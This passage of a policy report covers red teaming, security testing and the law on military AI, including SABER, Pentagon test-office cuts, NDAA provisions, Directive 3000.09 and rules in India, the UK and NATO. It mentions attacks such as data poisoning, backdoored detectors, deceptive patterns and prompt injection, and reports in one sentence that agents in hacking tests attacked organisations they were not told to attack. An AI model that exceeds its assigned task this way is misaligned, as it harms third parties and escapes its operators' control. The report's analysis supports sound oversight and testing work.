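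When a red team finds nothing, the weapon may be secure or the team may have been too weak. Its report should therefore state the team's time, skills and access. A commander can use a finding like "Four specialists with the weights and six weeks found no roof pattern that worked beyond 50 metres", but not "Passed red teaming". Shinghal's proposal to require red teaming for military AI would achieve little if it produced only statements of the second kind.

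DARPA started Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) because the Pentagon has little ability to test the security of AI already in the field. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, researchers have mostly tested poisoning, deceptive patches and model theft in simulations or controlled physical settings, so the risks on a real battlefield remain largely unknown. The programme aims to build an AI red team, with its own tools and techniques, that other testers can learn from.

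The red team will assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within a few years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that some groups of contractors together form the red team, while another group gives it details of the vehicles at the start of the programme and as the exercises take shape. DARPA reports that the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is particularly interested in how an enemy could combine different attacks.

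These documents describe SABER's plans and don't report results from its exercises. Those results will be most useful if they include failed attacks and record how much effort each attack took. RAND's Jeep trial and the car-park trial by Du and colleagues reached different conclusions about printed patterns, and neither combined a pattern with jamming or a cyber attack. An exercise that combined them could show whether a pattern too weak to work alone becomes dangerous when the operator has also lost the video link.

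### What testers need from the supplier

Under the manual, testers work with the program manager so that contracts give testers access to the training data, the trained weights and the training settings, in enough detail to check the developer's results. Testers also need the developer's record of failures. Each item supports different conclusions, so if a supplier withholds one, the force can claim less about the system.

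| Withheld item | What testers can no longer do | What they can still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Calculate deceptive patterns directly, or use backdoor scanners that need the weights | How often the detector fails in the conditions they try |
| Training records | Trace doubtful images and labels, or check whether test images were also used in training | How it performs on new images they collect themselves |
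| Failure logs | Learn which weaknesses the developer has already seen, or how many tests it ran | Only what their own tests show |

Failure logs matter because a supplier can choose which results to show. Suppose the munition fails 1 percent of the time and the supplier runs 14 separate series of 300 flights. The chance that at least one series contains no failures is about 50 percent. If the supplier presents only that series, the munition appears to meet the 1 percent limit with 95 percent confidence. The full log of 4,200 flights would contain about 42 failures. A supplier may honestly start a new series after fixing a fault, but the log should identify the fault, the change and the version that flew next.

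*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods for testing AI don't suit Pentagon programs, because the organisations that develop the systems are separate from the government bodies that test them. A researcher who trained a model can inspect any part of it, but a government tester may only be able to give it inputs and observe its outputs.

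Suppliers have good reason to be cautious about sharing a detector's weights and training data, which may be their most valuable property. Every laboratory that holds a copy gives an enemy another place to steal it from. Testers can reduce that risk by working on the supplier's computers, as long as they can bring their own test images and check that the delivered detector has the same fingerprint as the one they examined.

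A supplier's refusal to share the weights is harder to justify if the enemy will probably capture the weapon, because the enemy may then know more about the detector than the force's own testers do. If the supplier still refuses, testers shouldn't treat the refusal as evidence of a backdoor, but they can't report that they have checked for one properly. The force could then restrict the munition to attacks under an operator's control, or buy from another supplier.

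### Approving a model for one use

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, argues that the Pentagon should formally approve a model for one specific use instead of declaring it safe for government in general. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, he proposes that testers score the model's accuracy against the conditions of that mission. He would use general-purpose models to coordinate work and narrower tools, which testers have approved for each function, to carry it out. His benchmark is DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

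The proposal fits the statistics well, since a test provides little evidence about conditions it didn't include. The munition's approval could cover one version of the detector and one camera, for finding armoured vehicles by day in summer farmland from up to 500 metres. The munition's software has access to the time and usually to its position, so when there is no link it could block attacks at night or outside the approved region. A restriction on attacks in snow would be harder to enforce, because the software would first have to detect the snow.

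Approval for specific conditions can become expensive because each combination of conditions needs its own tests. Four seasons, day and night, and three kinds of terrain make 24 combinations. At 300 flights for each, the force would need 7,200 flights. Testers can manage with fewer by choosing flights that each provide information about several conditions at once, a method called design of experiments, which the Pentagon's test office recommends. The saving depends on assumptions about how the conditions interact. For example, a detector that works on snow in daylight and works at night without snow may still fail on snow at night.

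Users may also come to use a system for tasks it was not approved for. An officer who has an assistant for summarising public reports may start asking it where to send munitions, so the assistant's permissions should be limited to what its approved use requires.

A military force can trace a base model's origin and inspect its files once, then test each tool built on it separately. One general approval can reasonably cover those basic checks for every use, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the model is ready to help choose targets.

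The article is less convincing when it treats the highest-performing AI as the safest. That may be true when nobody interferes with the system, but the backdoored version of DINO scored higher on ordinary images than the clean versions of two other detectors. A red team still needs to study each specific use before it is approved.

### What US test policy covers

Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, applies to AI-enabled systems on every acquisition route, including the faster ones. Its language on security is stronger than that of most advice about AI. Tests of how well a weapon survives attack must include data poisoning, evasion, extraction and interrogation (querying a model to learn about it). The manual leaves testers to define how much testing is adequate, so it doesn't require 300 trials or any other fixed number.

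It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, such as the munition's detector. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until suitable test procedures mature. It therefore doesn't cover the brigade's language-model assistant, despite the danger from planted articles.

For testing during development, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers guidance on AI, and the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) prescribes procedures for cyber tests. The rules for operational testing may soon change, because the test office announced in March 2026 that it would help overhaul the department's test policy and manuals.

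### The cuts at the Pentagon's independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The armed services run most tests themselves. DOT&E oversees the tests of selected programs and reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress, so it can criticise a weapon that a service wants to buy.

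In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save $300 million a year. Military Times counted 94 staff before the order, but Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled.

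The office's remaining specialists told GAO that they now had more programs to cover, including some in fields they didn't know well. The gaps in their expertise included electronic warfare, a serious loss for testing weapons that the enemy will try to jam. The order also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the department's test data. The specialists lost access to that data for about two months, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which quotes GAO's findings.

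Critics fear that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO's interviews support that as a risk, but they include no case of a weapon reaching troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety, since the services would still do the testing. However, a second opinion is especially valuable for AI, because a service can run 300 faultless flights in good faith without noticing that they all used the same 30 trucks.

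The office has since recovered some positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows 45 authorised civilian positions in January 2026. Cyber assessment fell from 10 positions to 5 and then rose to 9. The list of programs under the office's oversight shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs left because they had ended or merged with others, so not all of the decline is lost oversight. But according to the letter from Warren's office, by February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier, a faster acquisition route. That matters for AI because DOT&E approves exceptions to Manual 5000.101 only for systems on its list.

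Congress has responded by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. It also ordered a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and had still not submitted the report by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

On 30 July 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that the law requires an unclassified version that anyone may distribute. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons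 testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) adds that Congress has used the reports to decide which programs to fund.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for some details, such as the nets and angles that defeat a detector. But other countries have had up to 25 years to copy the old reports, so removing them now probably protects little. For new weapons, the office could withhold the details of successful attacks and still publish whether testers had the weights, whether a red team took part, and how many serious faults remained unfixed.

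## Laws and policies on the security of military AI

A program that is short of time will usually drop voluntary tests before compulsory ones, so it matters which security rules are binding. A statute binds whoever it names, which in defence is often the department itself. A department's directive binds its own staff, while a supplier has to obey the law and its contract. Guidance, ethical principles and most international declarations bind nobody, although officials often copy their wording into later rules. A supplier can therefore ignore guidance that recommends a separate datalink key for each of the 1,000 example munitions, but if the contract requires separate keys, the force can refuse munitions delivered without them.

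### What Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law in which the US Congress sets policy for the Pentagon. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its broadest AI security requirement, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the defense secretary 180 days to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for all the department's AI. The policy must cover the whole life cycle, set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and require staff training.

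It also has to address seven named threats: model files that run malicious code when loaded, model tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. These are mainly threats to software and language models. The list omits patterns and decoys that deceive sensors. The Pentagon can add them because the list is a minimum, but a policy limited to the seven would not cover attacks that deceive the munition's camera.

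U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary to develop a security framework and then change the procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. The duty will apply to any organisation that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the department. It covers source code, model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. The munition's supplier would therefore have to protect its 50,000 training images as well as the finished detector. A labelling company that works for the supplier has no agreement with the Pentagon, so the new rules would apply to it only if they made the supplier pass the requirements on.

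The framework must require security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. It must also prioritize the most capable AI systems, and its highest level of protection must be similar to that of the government's national security systems. These two criteria can conflict. The munition's detector is a small model that can only find vehicles, yet tampering with it could kill people. For weapons, the harm a system can do is the better criterion.

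Congress also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of new requirements against how much they would slow AI down. That is reasonable, since troops may die waiting for a weapon that arrives late. But the benefits are harder to measure than the delay. A program manager can say that checking the training images will take six weeks, but nobody can say how likely the check is to prevent a disaster.

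Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from acquiring or using AI systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for national security work such as counterterrorism. The research exception is useful because testers need to study the models an enemy might use. The ban depends on suppliers disclosing their base models, since the Pentagon can't easily recognise a Chinese model that an American company has fine-tuned and renamed.

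U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives a team led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer until 1 June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include testing procedures, documentation and security requirements. The Pentagon then has until 1 January 2028 to assess every major AI system in operational use. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and an attack on the information system it affects could do serious harm.

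The number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous a weapon is. If 200 operators fly the example fleet, the fleet does not need this assessment, but an assistant that handles personnel records for 5,000 staff may. The threshold makes more sense for chatbots, because a flaw in a chatbot affects everyone who uses it.

Section 1507 may have a more immediate effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, it bars the secretary from eliminating certain red teams and cyber assessment units that support operational testing unless he first gives Congress a certification. After the cuts at the Pentagon's test office, this protects some of the people who would find faults.

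### Overdue policies and a suspended programme

The section 1512 policy was due on 16 June 2026, and a report to Congress on the department's AI security practices was due on 31 August. Three weeks before the second deadline, the Pentagon had not yet submitted the report, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Neither document appears to have been published by early December. The report may exist anyway, because the law requires the Pentagon only to send it to two committees. A missing policy is the bigger problem, since program managers and suppliers can't follow requirements they haven't seen.

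The contractor framework has no deadline. Congress asked only for a status update by 16 June 2026, as Crowell & Moring point out. The framework is supposed to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well contractors protect the department's data. CMMC started with a provision in the act for fiscal year 2020, but the Pentagon didn't finalise it until autumn 2025. At the same pace, the AI requirements would reach contractors in about 2031.

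They could take even longer. On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, due to begin on 10 November, and started a review meant to reduce the burden on companies while preserving security. Section 1513 still applies, but the department now has to build its AI framework on a scheme that it is also rewriting. For now, the munition's supplier is bound mainly by its own contract.

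Lawfare suggests that cybersecurity is one area of AI safety where Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI. But it says the assessment framework in section 1533 may focus less on safety than the text suggests, because the Pentagon's leaders want to remove whatever slows AI down. Both judgements are predictions, but the missing section 1512 policy is a reason to doubt that agreement on cybersecurity will produce rules on time.

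### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is a binding rule for autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The example munition is an autonomous weapon because "armoured vehicles in this area" describes a type of target, not a specific group, and the munition can finish an attack after losing its link.

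The directive requires cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures that match the possible consequences of an unintended attack or outside interference. Any AI in the weapon must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Testers must check the weapon against adaptive opponents and repeat cyber tests as development continues. They must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. The directive sets no time limit for reprogramming, so officials would have to judge whether 25 days to update the example fleet is fast enough.

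These duties cover deception better than the list in section 1512 does. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain as well as cyberattacks. But the directive's main aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level. It is meant to prevent failures such as an attack on a bus that a painted pattern has made look like an armoured vehicle. A pattern that hides a truck matters less under this definition, although it could still make the weapon useless.

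Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. In the second review, the officials verify that the security measures are in place, that testers considered enemy action, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, its data and its use. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Adding a new type of target would probably require a new review, but retraining the munition's detector on more pictures of the same vehicles probably wouldn't.

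Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised weapons that target equipment to defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. Both kinds must still meet the design and testing requirements.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review, where three officials can question whether a munition's cyber tests were adequate. The waiver doesn't cover the requirements on design and testing, which apply to every acquisition route, so a program with a waiver must still run those tests.

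The directive has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to software that is not a weapon, such as the example brigade's planning assistant, even if an officer sends munitions wherever the assistant recommends. It also excludes autonomous cyber tools, although agents in hacking tests have attacked real organisations that nobody told them to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing part of the first gap by treating the software that connects finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. The directive would then cover the assistant if it helped to choose targets, but not every chatbot in the department.

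### How closely projects follow the guidelines

For AI in general, the Pentagon relies on softer rules. In 2021, it issued a memo with six tenets of responsible AI, which encourage testing and real-time monitoring. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects about the tenets and published the results in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the 10 had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

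Ten projects are too few to estimate how common this is among the 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, an official who doesn't know whether monitoring will happen has probably not budgeted for it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, stressed that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The office that helps staff apply the tenets had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026, and GAO thinks it is unlikely to fill the rest.

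A guideline can become compulsory if a later rule refers to it. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy. The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 made part of the Tailoring Guide compulsory in the same way. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that teams must now record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If investigators later find a backdoor in a coding assistant, they could use this record to identify which programs contain code that it wrote.

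### The presidential orders of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No revised version appears to have become public by early December. Until one does, the 2023 text remains the best guide to what a weapon program must do.

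Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), worried about the speed of the rewrite, asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version speeds up fielding, shortens testing or reduces commanders' judgement over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for clearer definitions instead of a complete rewrite. Yearly reviews could help security because attacks on AI change quickly, but they could also disrupt it if a supplier on a three-year project has to meet three versions of the rules.

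The memorandum also asks for baseline AI security practices and standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October. White House officials review both before publication, and the testing methods may be classified. Publishing at least part of the testing methods would help, since suppliers can't design for a test they know nothing about.

Another clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which a mission depends, or change it significantly without the government's approval. This supports a rule that no update reaches a munition in the example fleet without the force's own signature. The clause also reflects the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic.

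As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that show "a pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. In principle, a company that keeps delivering insecure models could lose its contracts. But companies may find it hard to predict what would count as a breach, because the policies also cover matters such as free speech and ideological bias, and "a pattern of conduct" leaves officials a lot of discretion.

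The memorandum defines AI security as protection "from design through deployment", which leaves out capture, retraining and disposal. The baseline practices could still cover these later stages, and the testing methods are supposed to include ways to keep high-security systems sound while in use.

Three days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the secretary 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of the department's information systems through "appropriate and expeditious action". Almost any sensible step would satisfy that wording, so the order gives the munition's developer little guidance on what to build.

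The order's more specific provisions deal with AI as a tool for attackers. The National Security Agency's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence for new models. The benchmark measures how well a model can attack computers, not how well it resists attack. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate patches, which could help protect the ground station and the update server, but not the detector's weights.

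The US rules differ most in what happens if someone ignores them:

| Rule | Who has duties | Stage | Evidence required | Who can grant an exception | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Defense secretary | Whole life cycle | A policy and a report to Congress | Nobody named | No penalty named |
| Section 1513 | Secretary now, contractors later | Development, deployment, storage and hosting | For the framework to settle | Nobody named, but the cost of delay counts | For the procurement rules to settle |
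| Section 1532 | The department | Purchase and use | The system's origin | Secretary, case by case | The department may not use the system |
| Section 1533 | The department | Models in use and under consideration | A standard assessment | Nobody named | No penalty named |
| Directive 3000.09 | The department's own organisations | Design to monitoring in service | Tests, legal review and security measures | Deputy secretary, for the senior review only | No approval, so no fielding |
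| NSPM-11 | Agencies, and companies through contracts | Purchase and use | Security and performance tests | Agency heads, for up to a year | Loss of contracts |
| Order 14409 | Agencies; developers may volunteer | Cyber defence and the weeks before release | A classified benchmark of cyber skills | Not needed for a voluntary scheme | No penalty for developers |

### What Congress can do about a missed deadline

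Congress has no direct way to force the Pentagon to produce the AI security policy required by section 1512. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that legislators can't legally enforce such requirements against an unwilling executive, and have to use funding, hearings or, in the extreme, impeachment. It reports that the administration has disputed Congress's authority over some provisions of the 2026 act and refused to follow others. That doesn't show that the Pentagon is refusing to write the section 1512 policy, which may just be late.

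Funding conditions can be effective if they apply to something officials want. In the same act, Congress limited spending on a major command-and-control initiative until the secretary provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. It could similarly hold back part of an AI program's budget until the policy appears. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Pentagon may therefore face harder questions about the delay.

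Proposals from the House Armed Services Committee for the 2027 act would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The incident and vulnerability reports could warn other programmes that share a flawed base model. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports progress on separate rules in the Senate. None of these proposals is binding unless it becomes law, and the Senate's version of the act had stalled by the autumn.

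### The United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, known as JSP 936, in November 2024. Its first part is a directive, so the ministry's staff and the armed forces must follow it. Under JSP 936, the confidence people need in an AI system depends on how much they rely on it.

If officers use the brigade's assistant only to find reports, which they then read themselves, modest evidence about the assistant may be enough to justify trusting it. If they get used to it and stop opening the reports, they depend on it far more, and the old evidence is no longer enough, even though the software hasn't changed. Directive 3000.09 also requires monitoring for changes in use, but only for weapons. The British principle is therefore more useful for decision-support systems, as long as somebody notices when users' habits change.

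For cybersecurity in general, the ministry moved in 2023 from one-off accreditation to a policy called Secure by Design, which makes the people who own and deliver a capability accountable for its cyber risk throughout its life. They know the system better than an outside official would, but they also want to deliver it on time. In the American system, a separate official authorises use, which provides a more independent check but adds a step.

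Neither British policy automatically binds a private company. The ministry has to put its demands into the contract, as an American program manager does.

### India

In October 2024, General Anil Chauhan, then India's Chief of Defence Staff, launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) for the armed forces. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework comes with guidelines for evaluating systems according to their risk. Because security is among the principles, evaluators have a reason to ask about poisoned data and deceptive patterns as well as accuracy.

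ETAI is an evaluation method, not a law. In March 2026, the journalist Manu Pubby reported in the Economic Times on an AI policy covering all three services. Such an internal policy can bind officers through the chain of command, but it does not bind vendors until the ministry makes it a tender condition or a contract clause.

The cancelled drone contracts show how powerful a tender condition can be, and India could set such conditions for AI too. A tender for the example munition could require an ETAI evaluation, name the evidence that the vendor must hand over, and let the army reject the detector if the vendor won't identify its base model. Lieutenant General Shinghal called for a law on human control, which suggests that he did not consider existing policy enough.

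### NATO, China and international commitments

The clearest binding duty in international law concerns the legality of weapons, not their cybersecurity. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United Kingdom and China are parties to the protocol. The United States and India are not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of American autonomous weapons.

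A legal review can address security indirectly. If an enemy can easily make the munition's detector mistake buses for armoured vehicles, reviewers should ask whether commanders can still direct the weapon at military targets. But Article 36 doesn't specifically require them to run a red team or inspect the training data, and each state carries out its own review, usually in private.

In NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, the allies agreed that applications should have well-defined uses and that their safety, security and robustness should be tested throughout their life cycle. The Pentagon's ethical principles contain almost the same sentence. A shared standard helps allies that want to connect their systems, since a poorly secured update server in one country could expose another's drones. However, the principles are political commitments that set no maximum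 failure rate, and an ally that ignores them faces no legal penalty.

China's main public statement on military AI is a position paper it submitted to a United Nations weapons conference in 2021. In it, China calls on states to make AI more secure, reliable and controllable, and to keep weapons under human control. These aims resemble NATO's, but a position paper addressed to other governments is weak evidence of what the Chinese army requires of its suppliers. The paper doesn't show, for example, whether a Chinese drone detector must pass an adversarial test, or who could waive that test.

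In 2025, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a group of international experts, published the report *Responsible by Design*, which applies the idea behind security by design to responsibility as a whole. The commission can only make recommendations. Governments also exchanged views on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, but such discussions create no duties until states agree on a text and put it into their own rules.

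An agreement on security would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because inspectors can count missiles but can't see from outside whether a detector has a backdoor. States would also hesitate to show rivals their model weights or test results. They could more realistically start by each publishing their testing requirements and saying who can waive them. The United States already does this in Directive 3000.09 without revealing how to defeat any particular weapon.

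## Fielding AI quickly while keeping it secure

Accelerated fielding, known in India as fast-track induction, means bringing a system into service through a shorter procurement and testing process than normal. Armed forces choose it when they judge, sometimes correctly, that waiting is more dangerous than using a system with known gaps.

### The case for speed

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took about 11 years on average to acquire a new military capability. It now takes 18 months, or as little as six months for small expendable systems, according to CSIS figures in Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026). Russia also adapts quickly. Within weeks, it tries makeshift changes to its Geran attack drones in combat, mass-produces the ones that work and drops the others.

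A slow buyer may receive equipment that is already out of date. Pant and K (2026) write in *The Many Firsts In India's New Defence Acquisition Policy* that AI, drones and cyber tools develop in cycles of 18 to 36 months. India's defence ministry wants to cut the time it takes to buy a weapon from about six years to two, according to The New Indian Express' *Government seeks feedback on draft DAP 2026, pushes 'owned by India'*. Two to four technology cycles can pass during a six-year purchase.

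Delay also leads to deaths, but they are harder to trace. If the example munition saved one soldier a week, a six-month review would result in 26 more deaths, and investigators wouldn't blame the review for any of them. A mistaken strike on a bus leaves victims, wreckage and an approval signed by an official. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to wait too long.

Speed can improve security. An enemy who has captured a munition can keep using a net that deceives its detector until the force changes the detector. A force that can retrain, test and install a new detector in a month gives the enemy less time than one that needs a year. Signed updates and automated tests make this speed possible, so some security work also makes a force faster.

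The argument is strongest for weapons that troops need now against opponents who adapt every few weeks. It is much weaker for personnel software or for a weapon that nobody expects to use soon.

### The American AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo in which the Department of War (2026) committed to becoming an "AI-first" force. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

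Hegseth didn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a model does what its users or developers intend. In that sense, his sentence about alignment covers an agent that exceeds its task, but not an enemy who plants a backdoor. The memo still affects security, because it lists authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. But Hegseth also asks for secure data centres and a secure way to develop office agents.

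Several of its orders have deadlines:

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Each service, command and agency names at least three AI projects to accelerate | 30 days |
| Seven leading projects, including agents for battle management, give a first demonstration with users | Six months |
| Contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" | 180 days |
| Vendors' newest models reach the department's users | Within 30 days of each public release |

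The last order is the hardest to combine with security testing. If a team needs three weeks to retest the example brigade's planning assistant with a new model, it has nine days left to install the model and fix any problems found in testing. A team responsible for two such tools would miss the deadline. The enemy can also start experimenting with a public model on the day of its release, up to 30 days before the brigade gets it. The 30-day target is more reasonable for office tools with few permissions than for software that helps direct weapons.

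A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. It can't cancel the duties that Congress imposed in the 2026 defence act, but it could probably waive parts of Directive 3000.09 and the manual for testing AI, which are department policy. The board can be useful because some requirements are obsolete, but it would be safer if it had to record which risk each waiver created and who accepted it.

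Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy AI, and said future funding would depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. A project that spends six weeks on red teaming will look worse on deployment speed, and the flaws it prevents won't appear in any of these figures. Adding the number of overdue security fixes to the monthly reports would take little extra work.

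### India's faster routes

India currently buys weapons under its Defence Acquisition Procedure (DAP) of 2020. The ministry released a draft replacement, DAP 2026, on 10 February 2026, and Outlook Business' *DAP 2026 Explained* gave 1 April as the expected starting date. In October, the defence secretary said he expected final approval before the end of the year, according to Indian Defense News' *'All Being Processed At Highest Levels'* (2026). Business Standard reports that it was still a draft on 10 November.

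The draft would let the technical and commercial stages of a purchase run at the same time and would remove some layers of approval. Neither change has to weaken security. For example, officials could negotiate the price while engineers examine the munition's radio, which would save time without making the examination less thorough.

The draft's Fast Track Procedure is riskier. It is for urgent cases in which the standard timeline would endanger readiness. Pant and K explain that it minimises trials and gives priority to equipment that is already in service or has performed well abroad.

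This preference makes sense for an engine or a warhead, because years of use reveal most of their faults, but it is a weaker safeguard for a trained model. A detector that worked in European farmland may do poorly in the Himalayas, and if the supplier retrains it on Indian images, the new version has no service record. An enemy may also have captured the weapon abroad and shared what it learned. A buyer on this route could accept the foreign evidence on the airframe and warhead, and spend the limited trial time on the detector and the datalink.

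Another draft rule would help to limit early risks. When a prototype from one of the government's two main innovation schemes passes its trials, the service that sponsored it would have to place a pilot order. If the pilot order for the example munition is small, the army can learn from it before buying 1,000.

In June 2026, India's defence ministry gave the services more power to buy for themselves. The new limits cover decisions worth more than 1.25 trillion rupees, according to The Pioneer's *Defence Minister Rajnath Singh releases DFPDS-2026* (2026). More headquarters will be able to buy AI without waiting for the ministry, and each will need someone who can judge a supplier's security evidence.

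Taking shortcuts in an emergency purchase can waste time. India reportedly cancelled emergency contracts for 400 logistics drones over their Chinese components. Opening one sample drone before signing might have taken a few days. But during Operation Sindoor, India's military operation against Pakistan in May 2025, commanders needed supplies urgently and went directly to companies, as Indian Defense News reports. Security staff could prepare for such emergencies by inspecting likely products in peacetime and giving commanders a list of approved ones.

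### How race pressure lowers the bar

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that racing to adopt AI can create the weakness it is meant to prevent. The paper distinguishes risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will accept, from a risk threshold, the measured level above which somebody must act. Governments have not agreed on either for AI. Without such agreement, developers and their supporters argue that China will win unless the United States moves faster. Forces then accept systems that would have failed older safety standards, and those systems give China more to attack.

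Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr helped found modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race, yet he proposed strict numerical limits on risk. His upper limit for nuclear power was about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought technical experts in a democracy should calculate the risk and leave others to decide whether it is acceptable.

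Engineers still use numerical thresholds. Khlaaf and West give the example of safety integrity levels, which set how often a protective function may fail when needed. Level 2 allows failure rates between 0.1 and 1 percent, and level 3 between 0.01 and 0.1 percent. For the rule that stops the example munition from attacking after it loses its link, about 300 trials without a failure would barely be enough to claim level 2, and level 3 would take about 3,000.

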